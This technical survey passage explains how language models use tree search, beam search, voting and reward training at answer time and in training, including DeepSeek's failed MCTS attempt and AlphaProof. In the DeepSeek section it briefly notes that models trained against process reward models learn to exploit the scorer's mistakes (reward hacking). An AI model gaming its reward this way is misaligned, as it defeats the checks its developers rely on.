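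A second method, SSDP, merges branches that seem similar in meaning. It reached an answer for more than two-thirds of the problems with a limit of 3,000 tokens, but it generated only about 2,000 tokens per problem whatever the limit, because merging left it with no branches to extend. On the GSM8K school problems, the smaller model ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems. Mahila and colleagues used the settings that the methods' inventors chose, and settings adapted to each limit might do better.

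Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, made the search itself depend on the remaining budget. Their version of MCTS tracks

ρ = 1 − tokens used / token budget,

which falls from 1 to 0 during the search. It multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ, so after 7,500 of 10,000 tokens the bonus counts only a quarter as much. As ρ falls, the program also favours branches closer to a finished answer and opens fewer new ones. It explores widely at first and then concentrates on completing its best solutions.

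On the hardest MATH500 problems, this raised the accuracy of MCTS by 4 to 8 percentage points with a budget of 10,000 tokens, depending on the model, and by 1 to 5 points with 30,000. At the smaller budget, ordinary MCTS was less accurate than independent sampling with all three models. The budget counts only the tokens that the language model writes, not the computation used by a scorer with 7 billion parameters. Tree search uses this scorer more often than best-of-N does, so comparisons at equal budgets favour tree search.

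### What serving software supports

Serving software is built mainly around sampling, although several programs offer beam search. In the open-source program vLLM, beam search has separate settings from sampling, and the documentation describes it as "not supported by OpenAI". vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* page lists it as an option for ordinary text and chat, off by default. For speech transcription, the same page describes it as "highly inefficient" while work on the cache continues. The text and chat settings include none for MCTS, and Kim and colleagues had to build their own MCTS on top of vLLM.

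vLLM's developers have also moved the beam search code out of the core engine, which schedules and runs the model, and into the part of the program that receives requests. They planned to remove a related option, "best_of", which generates several texts and returns the most probable. In *Deprecation of the best_of Sampling Parameter in vLLM V1*, the developer WoosukKwon listed low usage and a simpler, faster system among his reasons.

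Support for beam search varies among other programs. xLLM's *Offline service* page explains how to turn it on by setting a width. The contributor stnie (2025) added it to one of the samplers in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM in October 2025 and noted, "Performance needs to be improved".

If a commercial API doesn't offer beam search, customers can imitate it only if the API returns the probabilities of several possible next tokens. They would also have to send new requests at every step, which adds further delay.

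### Token trees that save time

Some servers do process small token trees, but they do it to speed up generation. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* lists speculative decoding among the features of a modern serving system. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Because reading the weights takes most of the time, checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one.

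Suppose the large model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program accepts a guessed token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's, up to a maximum of 1. It accepts three-quarters of the guesses of A, so A appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of cases. It accepts every guess of B, which accounts for another 20 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent, it rejects A and writes B instead, which brings B to 40 per cent. These rates match the large model's probabilities. For greedy decoding, the program accepts a guess if it is the large model's most probable token.

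The draft model can also propose a tree of guesses. Chan and colleagues describe a method called SpecInfer, in which the draft model builds the tree by beam search and the large model checks every branch in one pass. If each guess in a chain of four has a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, a pass yields 2.8 tokens on average, including the one the large model always adds. If two guesses at each position raise the chance to 85 per cent, the average is 3.7, but the full tree contains 30 guessed tokens. On a busy server, checking them takes capacity away from other requests.

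A user makes a similar point to vLLM's developers in the forum question *What is the recommended way to support dynamic pruning for speculative decoding*. The user says the program's trees have a fixed shape and suggests cutting unlikely branches to avoid unnecessary work.

The exact forms of speculative decoding leave the probability of every possible output unchanged, so the tree can't make an answer better or worse. The tree needs no value function, because the large model's probabilities determine which guesses are accepted. A poor guess only wastes some computation.

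## What did developers adopt instead of tree search?

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a reasoning model with Monte Carlo tree search before it released its R1 model in January 2025. When that failed, it used rewards to train a model to write one long solution instead. Other developers have done the same, often also having the model make several independent attempts at each problem.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

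DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, modelled its attempt on AlphaZero, in which search and training improve each other:

1. Prompt the language model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that the search can treat each step as a move.
2. Use MCTS to find answers to a collection of problems, guided by a value model trained in advance.
3. Train both the language model and the value model on the results.
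4. Repeat with the improved models.

This did not work at scale. A text can continue in many more ways than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. But the search sometimes got stuck in local optima, which are solutions better than nearby ones but worse than others elsewhere in the tree. Training a value model to judge individual steps was also hard. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors also affect the solutions used in the next round of training.

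DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. In general reasoning, it's hard to define a step and harder to tell whether it is correct. A language model trained against such a scorer also learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

DeepSeek still thinks MCTS can improve answers when it has a good value model from the start, but its attempt to use search to improve the models round after round failed. DeepSeek gives no accuracy figures or computing budget for the attempt, so it's hard to know whether a better design would have succeeded.

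Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the same month, without MCTS, value functions or process reward models. A value function can work against this kind of training because it gives every wrong step a low score, and a model has to take some wrong steps to learn how to recover from them.

### Training on final answers

DeepSeek first trained a model named R1-Zero, using reward training alone and no worked examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 problems and treated each of them as follows:

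1. Sample 16 complete solutions.
2. Give each solution a reward for a correct final answer, which a program checks, and for following the required format.
3. Compare each solution's reward with the average of its group.
4. Adjust the network to make the tokens of above-average solutions more probable and those of below-average solutions less probable.

The size of the adjustment depends on the solution's advantage,

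A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 solutions. Suppose that four of them are correct and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. All the tokens in a solution share the same advantage, including any mistakes in a solution that ended well. The group average takes the place of PPO's value network.

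R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, generating about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The solutions also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. This probably happened because solutions in which the model catches its mistakes are more often correct, so training made such behaviour more likely.

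For R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rewards, partly to make the reasoning easier to read. On a set of competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

### Backtracking without leaving the path

Even a very long chain of thought is a single path through the token tree. When a model writes "Wait, that can't be right" and starts on a different approach, the program keeps adding tokens to the same text rather than returning to an earlier node. The model's next-token probabilities, not a separate scorer, determine when it gives up on an approach. Reward training has built into those probabilities some of the lookahead that a search would provide.

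In a chain of thought, failed attempts stay in the model's context, so the model can reuse a partial result or avoid an approach it has already ruled out. Ordinary tree search lacks this advantage because a new branch usually contains none of the text from the branches that failed. However, a search program keeps a record of every node, while a model has to work out from its own text what it has tried and what remains, and it may skip some options and repeat others.

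*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) found both kinds of mistake in models from early 2025. In a Game of 24 with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. QwQ-32B went back and forth between two ideas 90 times and ran out of tokens.

Lu and colleagues also estimate how quickly skipped branches add up. If a model keeps the right branch open with probability q at each decision, a problem has m solutions, and each solution is d levels deep, the chance of finding at least one is

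1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

If q is 0.95 and there are five solutions, the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at a depth of 10 but only 34 per cent at a depth of 50. It would look almost perfect on a test of shallow problems. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the solutions as independent, although in a real tree they share their first branches.

### Training on written-out searches

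A model can also learn to search in text from examples, without reward training. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) taught a model this way using Countdown, a version of Game of 24 in which the target number varies. They ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 problems and wrote each search out as text, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier positions. Only 57 per cent of these searches reached the target.

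A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these texts, solved 51.3 per cent of new problems. The same kind of model, trained only on the shortest correct solutions, solved 25.7 per cent, even though its training data contained many more correct solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search models solved 36 per cent of the training problems that the original strategies had failed on.

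A written-out search with five starting numbers can run to 60,000 tokens, but this model could process only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that the original method kept its examples short by using rules of thumb to narrow the search, which made the searches less successful.

The comparison also favours the search model, because one written-out search contains many attempts at the problem, while the other model made only one.

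### One long search or many short attempts

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model using the same amount of computation for each. One model learned from written-out searches and wrote a single long search for each problem. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts. A problem counted as solved if any of those attempts was correct, which is fair for puzzles because their answers are easy to check.

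With equal computation, independent attempts did better on Countdown and backtracking did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the depth of the search. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three moves, but a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. If a model gets each Countdown move right half the time, one attempt succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time, and 30 attempts almost always include a success. If it fills each Sudoku cell correctly 90 per cent of the time, one attempt solves the puzzle only 0.18 per cent of the time, and 30 attempts solve it about 5 per cent of the time. With backtracking, the model can correct a wrong cell without starting over.

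The backtracking model also did worse on Countdown because it had learned to imitate inefficient searches. Larger models did no better because they copied the same strategies. A version that didn't write out the last step of each search performed almost as well as the model that made independent attempts.

On Countdown, reward training raised the backtracking model's score to nearly 70 per cent, well above the 57 per cent of the searches it had learned from. The other model became much better on its first attempt, but extra attempts now helped little because its attempts had become too similar. All the models were tiny, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

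Some problems can't be solved by short attempts, however many the model makes. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a puzzle with two separate paths of connected points, where the model must say which of two endpoints is on the same path as the starting point. The proof assumes that each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of one point. For paths of length 20, 19 lookups are always enough. With nine or fewer, the chance of a correct answer is exactly 50 per cent, and a vote among a million such attempts does no better. On a related puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek also needed many more attempts to compensate when its reasoning was slightly shorter.

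These results suggest that a chain of thought has to be long enough to hold all the steps that depend on one another. Once it is, starting a new chain may be more useful than continuing the old one. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that already write long chains, including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5. It compared sampling several answers independently with showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a new one. Independent sampling did better on both AIME 2025 and programming problems.

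Gu and colleagues tested three possible explanations:

- **Voting.** Independent sampling ends in a vote or another way of choosing among answers. Using the same method on the sequential answers did not close the gap, and neither did a perfect checker.
- **Longer prompts.** Earlier answers make the prompt longer. But putting 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at 63.2 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent without it.
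- **Less exploration.** Models that saw their earlier answers thought for less time and often made only small changes. On one measure, where 1 is the maximum, the average similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's programming answers was 0.88 with independent sampling and 0.97 when the model had seen all its earlier ones.

The third explanation fits best, although similar answers don't prove that a lack of exploration caused the gap.

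Training can make sequential attempts more useful. In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons for a while, summarizes its progress in a paragraph or two, discards the full reasoning and starts again from the summary. Wu, Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use these summaries well, with a budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, its accuracy rose from 40 per cent with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70 per cent with 512,000. Gu and colleagues' models had no such training, which may be why they benefited less from their earlier work.

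### Parallel thinking

Developers can combine long chains with independent attempts. In methods such as majority voting and best-of-N, which *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) calls parallel thinking, each sample can be a long chain of thought with its own backtracking.

DeepSeek measured how much voting adds to R1's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A single attempt was correct 79.8 per cent of the time, and a vote over 64 attempts was correct on 86.7 per cent of the problems. At least one of the 64 attempts was correct on 90.0 per cent, so using a perfect checker to choose among them would have solved only one more problem than voting did. A tree search over the same solutions would therefore have gained little on this test, though a search that went beyond them might have found solutions that none of the 64 attempts contained.

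Voting helped GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long chains of thought, much less. With 64 attempts, its score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. DeepSeek explains that GPT-4o rarely backtracks or corrects itself, so more attempts mostly repeat its mistakes. But the two models also differ in training and much else, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from backtracking.

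A model can also read the finished attempts and write a new answer instead of counting votes. *HeavySkill* (2026) reports that this consistently beat majority voting. It helped even on questions where fewer than half of the 16 attempts were correct, which voting often gets wrong. It made some answers worse, but the gains were much larger than the losses.

Some commercial products make several attempts at a problem in parallel. Google said that the Deep Think mode of Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, used parallel thinking, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 pro, released the same year, used parallel test-time compute. Neither company disclosed how many attempts its system made or how it combined them, so outsiders can't tell whether the attempts were fully independent or shared some of their text, as branches do in a tree search.

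### The theory that OpenAI used tree search

In late 2023, press reports about an unreleased OpenAI project named Q* led many people to guess that the company had combined a language model with tree search. The name resembles both Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, and A*, a search algorithm. The guesses continued after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) offered a roadmap for reproducing o1, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSearch* that research on guiding language models with MCTS and beam search grew after o1's release.

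OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a chain of thought before answering. It didn't publish the training algorithm or say whether tree search had produced any of the training data. R1 later matched o1 on AIME 2024 without tree search, scoring 79.8 per cent to o1's 79.2.

### Tree search as a training tool

Tree search is easier to use in training than in answering users' questions, because in training the correct answers are known, no user is waiting, and the model can afterwards answer without search. Research on tree search in training has continued, most recently with *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026).

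*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the independent solutions used in ordinary reward training with small trees. For each problem, the program writes six complete solutions, finds the two tokens in each where the model was least certain, and samples two new endings from each of those points. This produces 30 solutions with about as many tokens as 16 independent ones, and it takes only two rounds of generation, whereas MCTS needs many. In the paper's tests, ordinary MCTS was less likely than independent sampling to find a correct solution with the same number of tokens.

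The tree also shows which parts of a solution helped. The value of a step is the share of the solutions passing through it that end in a correct answer. Its reward is

(value − average for the problem) + (value − value of the previous step),

divided by the square root of the number of solutions that pass through it, because those solutions all repeat the step in training. Suppose that 30 per cent of all the solutions to a problem are correct. Two of the five that share a certain beginning are correct, and so are two of the three that share the next step. The values are 0.4 for the beginning and 0.67 for the next step, which therefore gets (0.37 + 0.27) / √3, or about 0.37.

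The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and one programming test. The models answered without any search.

| Starting model | Before reward training | Trained on independent solutions | Trained on trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on R1's solutions | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Trees helped all three models, but the comparison isn't entirely equal. Although both methods generated about the same number of tokens, the tree method trained on nearly twice as many solutions at each step, which takes more computation.

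DeepSearch uses a full Monte Carlo tree search in training. Searching every problem this way would take too long, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues use it only on problems the model usually fails, and they save correct solutions for later rounds. On very hard problems, building one tree took about 18 minutes. The program compares all the unfinished solutions in the tree and extends the most promising one, instead of starting each simulation from the root. If it finds no correct solution, it trains the model on the wrong solution the model was most confident about. This gave an average accuracy of 62.95 per cent, against 62.09 per cent with a random wrong solution.

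The experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had about 24,000 GPU hours of reward training (one GPU hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). The table compares average accuracy on six mathematics tests after further training with and without tree search.

| Further training | Steps | GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
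| Ordinary | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| With tree search | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

Ordinary training had almost stopped improving the model, and tree search added 1.25 points in a fraction of the time. But the gain is small and depended on many design details. The first version of the method lowered accuracy to 60.27 per cent, and the method beat the starting model only after changes to how the program assigned credit to each step.

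TreeRL and DeepSearch calculate the value of each step from finished solutions whose answers they can check, instead of training a separate value model, which was one of the main obstacles in DeepSeek's attempt. A model answering a new question usually has no such check.

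## Where are beam search and tree search in use?

In some tasks, a program can reliably check a system's finished answer, even when the question is new. A proof assistant can verify a proof that nobody has seen before, and a compiler can reject a faulty program. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* concludes that tree search works best on such tasks. Beam search doesn't need a check if the most probable text is the one the user wants, as in a few tasks where the input largely determines the output.

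### Short, closely determined outputs

In speech recognition, the recording largely determines the words. OpenAI's program for Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, uses beam search with a width of 5 by default. If the transcript is too repetitive or its average probability is too low, the program tries again by sampling at a higher temperature.

Small beams have also long been standard in translation, but Garcia Gilabert and colleagues say that people now prefer translations produced by minimum Bayes risk decoding.

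Some recommendation systems generate codes instead of sentences. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, gave each product a code of a few tokens and trained a network to generate the code of the product a customer would choose next. Beam search suits this task because all the codes have the same length, so short ones have no advantage. It also produces the ranked list a shop needs. A beam of 20 returns 20 different codes, while 20 samples would often repeat the most popular products.

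### Measuring memorized text

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, which raises copyright and privacy concerns. To measure this, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculate the probability that it will continue with the next 50. Calculating the probability of an exact copy takes a single run of the network. But a model may also produce near-copies, with a changed comma or spelling, and more than 10¹² texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Measuring a total probability of 0.001 reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 continuations per passage.

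*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses beam search to estimate the probability that a model will generate a near-copy of a text. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The search keeps 20 partial texts at each step and considers the 40 most probable next tokens for each. At the last step it keeps all 800 candidates instead of pruning them, then adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have missed some near-copies.

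Beam search finds most of the relevant texts because a memorized passage stays close to the model's first choices. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001, which over 50 tokens requires a geometric average of 0.87 per token. A token that isn't the most probable one has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is less than 0.001, so an extractable text can depart from the model's first choice at no more than nine positions. A beam's lack of variety is usually a weakness, but it helps here because the aim is to collect nearly identical texts.

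An early Llama model gave the exact continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 0.14. Beam search also found near-copies, which brought the total probability to at least 0.72. Greedy decoding missed the exact text. On Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, greedy decoding reproduced 0.61 per cent exactly and 1.62 per cent nearly, while beam search showed that at least 2.57 per cent were extractable. The extraction rate stayed near zero for articles written after the model's training data ended.

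Another version of the method drops a partial text as soon as no continuation could bring it within five edits of the original. This saves computation and leaves more room in the beam for texts that can still meet that limit.

### Staying within a length limit

A similar rule helps when a model writes data for another program to read. JSON, a common format for such data, puts text in quotation marks, lists in brackets and records in braces. Several tools block any token that would break the grammar, but they don't track how many tokens are left. If the model reaches its length limit before closing every bracket, the other program can't read the result.

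*TruncProof* allows a token only if

tokens so far + 1 + fewest tokens needed to finish afterwards ≤ limit.

A parser tracks which brackets and quotation marks are open. Before generation starts, the program takes about five seconds to calculate the shortest way to complete each kind of element, so it can quickly estimate the remaining length at every step. For example, the limit might be 40 tokens, with 37 already written and the text inside a string, within a list, within a record. Closing all three takes a quotation mark, a bracket and a brace, which brings the total to 40. Another word would make it 41, so the program blocks every token that would continue the string.

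This guarantees valid JSON but not the right content. The table shows results for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on 100 tasks, with a length limit 10 per cent above the length of the correct answer. SynCode is a tool that enforces only the grammar.

| Method | Valid JSON | Exactly correct | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynCode, greedy decoding | 4% | 0% | 24 ms |
| SynCode, beam search | 1% | 0% | 54 ms |
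| TruncProof, greedy decoding | 100% | 21% | 26 ms |
| TruncProof, beam search | 100% | 37% | 61 ms |
| TruncProof, MCTS | 100% | 58% | 518 ms |

The MCTS in this experiment looked for probable text. It completed each branch greedily and scored the result by the average probability of its tokens. Searching for probable text often makes ordinary writing worse, but here the length rule makes probability a useful score. Models tend to waste tokens on spaces and line breaks, and then have to cut the content short with improbable tokens. The greedy completions reveal this problem before the program commits to the wasteful path. With SynCode, a text that breaks off at the limit can still have a high average probability, so beam search can still return it.

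The correct answers are roughly 65 tokens long, and generating a message of that length takes about half a minute with MCTS and under two seconds with greedy decoding.

### Checking programs as they are written

Code has to follow stricter rules than JSON, and it also has to work. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) combines six decoding methods with several kinds of checks. Some, such as the syntax check, apply to unfinished code. Tests can run only on a complete program, so a search has to use their results to guide later attempts.

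A method called ASAp does this by adjusting the probabilities of earlier tokens. At first it assumes that every path can lead to a valid program. When an attempt fails, it lowers the estimates for all the tokens on the path. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.7, or B, with probability 0.3, and ASAp finds through failed attempts that 60 per cent of the probability after A goes to invalid programs. The weight of A falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the next attempt is slightly more likely to start with B.

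The table gives results for CodeLlama-7B on short Python problems. The checks covered syntax, comments and some of each problem's tests, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the hidden tests.

| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without checks | 32.3% | 2.3 seconds |
| Sampling with checks | 60.7% | 3.2 seconds |
| Beam search with checks | 63.0% | 16.1 seconds |
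| MCTS with checks | 65.3% | 78.4 seconds |
| ASAp with checks | 68.9% | 84.1 seconds |

Adding the checks to sampling gained 28 points and took less than a second longer. MCTS added another 4.6 points but took 24 times as long. In a separate experiment, Princis and colleagues tuned each method for a limit of about 10 seconds per problem. MCTS then solved 50.4 per cent of the test problems, hardly more than the 49.6 per cent solved by a single sample without checks. Sampling with checks solved 55.7 per cent. Sequential Monte Carlo did best, at 59.2 per cent. It extends several random programs together and replaces those that fail a check with copies of the others.

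Backtracking was more useful for Rust, a language with strict rules about types and memory. When a line failed the check, the search returned to the start of the line and lowered the score of the rejected path. To check an unfinished function, it closed the open brackets and added a placeholder for the missing result. Each check took about a second, so the search checked only the most promising candidate. The share of programs that compiled rose from 63.8 to 88.3 per cent, while the average time rose from 4.7 to 21.4 seconds.

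Developers can't easily try most of these methods with standard software. Hugging Face's widely used library supports only two of the six that Princis and colleagues studied, sampling and beam search, because it doesn't keep a record of the tree.

### Searching for formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A user builds a proof with short commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual way to automate proof writing, in which a trained model proposes tactics and a tree search tries them and backtracks when they fail.

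DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a system modelled on AlphaZero, whose search works as follows:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the proof state, proposes six tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.
2. Lean runs the tactics. Those that fail drop out, and each of the others leads to a new proof state.
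3. If a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, the search treats each part as a separate problem and must solve them all.
4. The search concentrates on the most promising states and samples additional tactics at important points, so it isn't limited to the first six.

Each tactic has a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits, its value is that of the part with the longest proof. A split into parts that need three and seven more tactics has a value of −7, while a split into two parts that need five each has a value of −5. Both splits need ten tactics in total, but the second has the higher value, so the system favours dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

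Lean makes this search much safer than one guided only by a process reward model. A bad value estimate can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid one, so a larger search doesn't increase the risk of returning a convincing error. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, though, so a mistake in translating the problem into Lean could still lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

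AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, which another model had produced from 1 million problems in ordinary language. In half of its attempts, it tried to disprove the statement. Hubert and colleagues started with 250 simulations per attempt and allowed 17 per cent more after each failure, up to 16,000. This phase took about 80,000 TPU days. A TPU day is one day of computation on one of Google's AI chips.

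The table shows how results improve with more computation per problem. The first test contains mostly school competition problems. The second contains past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry problems, and the third contains problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method and computation per problem | School competitions | IMO | Putnam |
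|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. The gain varied widely by subject. On the IMO problems, accuracy rose from 38.6 to 61.3 per cent in number theory, but only from 11.2 to 13.5 per cent in combinatorics.

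The last two rows show a second way to use computation. AlphaProof generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying the original again. Training on variants solved many problems that a longer search had not solved, but it used at least 100 times as much computation as 12 hours of search.

Ordinary training also reduced the need for search. The final system solved about 30 per cent of the IMO problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with far more simulations.

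At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, in the silver-medal range and one point below gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants of the problem for each of its three proofs, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

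### Provers that write whole proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a formal proof and an explanation in ordinary language, rather than searching over individual tactics. In Hubert and colleagues' comparison, it solved 88.9 per cent of the school problems. HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system that used a form of MCTS, had solved 41.0 per cent, so a better model without tree search could far outperform an older model with it.

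On the harder Putnam problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3 per cent, while AlphaProof solved 27.9 per cent with two TPU minutes per problem. But the systems also differ in their training, and DeepSeek's computing budget isn't listed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of AlphaProof's advantage comes from the search.

More recent provers do much better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. AxiomProver has also proved Fel's conjecture, which had been an open problem in algebra. These systems are agents, in which a language model works over many rounds and can use tools such as Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5 learned during training to call its tools.

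An agent can try a proof, read Lean's error messages and revise its work without a program that maintains a search tree. Strong results in formal mathematics are therefore not evidence of tree search unless the developers report using it.

### Searching games and complete drafts

Chess also has exact rules, and a short text can describe a position completely. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., 2024) trained language models to predict the result of each move and the value of the new position, then compared two ways of searching. In external search, a separate program ran MCTS with the model's predictions. In internal search, the model wrote a small search tree as text before choosing a move.

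The model played better with either method than without search, and the strongest system reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than a conventional chess engine. The search tree was made of chess moves, not tokens, and the model had learned reliable values for the positions.

Tree search can also avoid unfinished text by making every node a complete draft. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* describes two mathematical systems that do this, LLaMA-Berry and MCTSr, where each branch is a revision of an earlier solution. The search program can then score every node directly, but the model has to write a whole draft for each one. For a tree of 500 drafts with 2,000 tokens each, it has to write a million tokens.

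*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, by Aygün and colleagues, describes a 2025 Google system that uses tree search to write scientific software. A language model rewrites an existing program, the system runs the new version and measures its performance, and the tree search selects which program to revise next. If a revision makes a program worse, the search can return to an earlier version and try a different revision.

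The system found 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that outscored the best human-written methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In such projects, a better program can justify hours of computation, and the score measures how well the program performs on data, not how a language model rates the code. A program can still fit the scoring data too closely, so researchers have to test the winner on data the search has not used.
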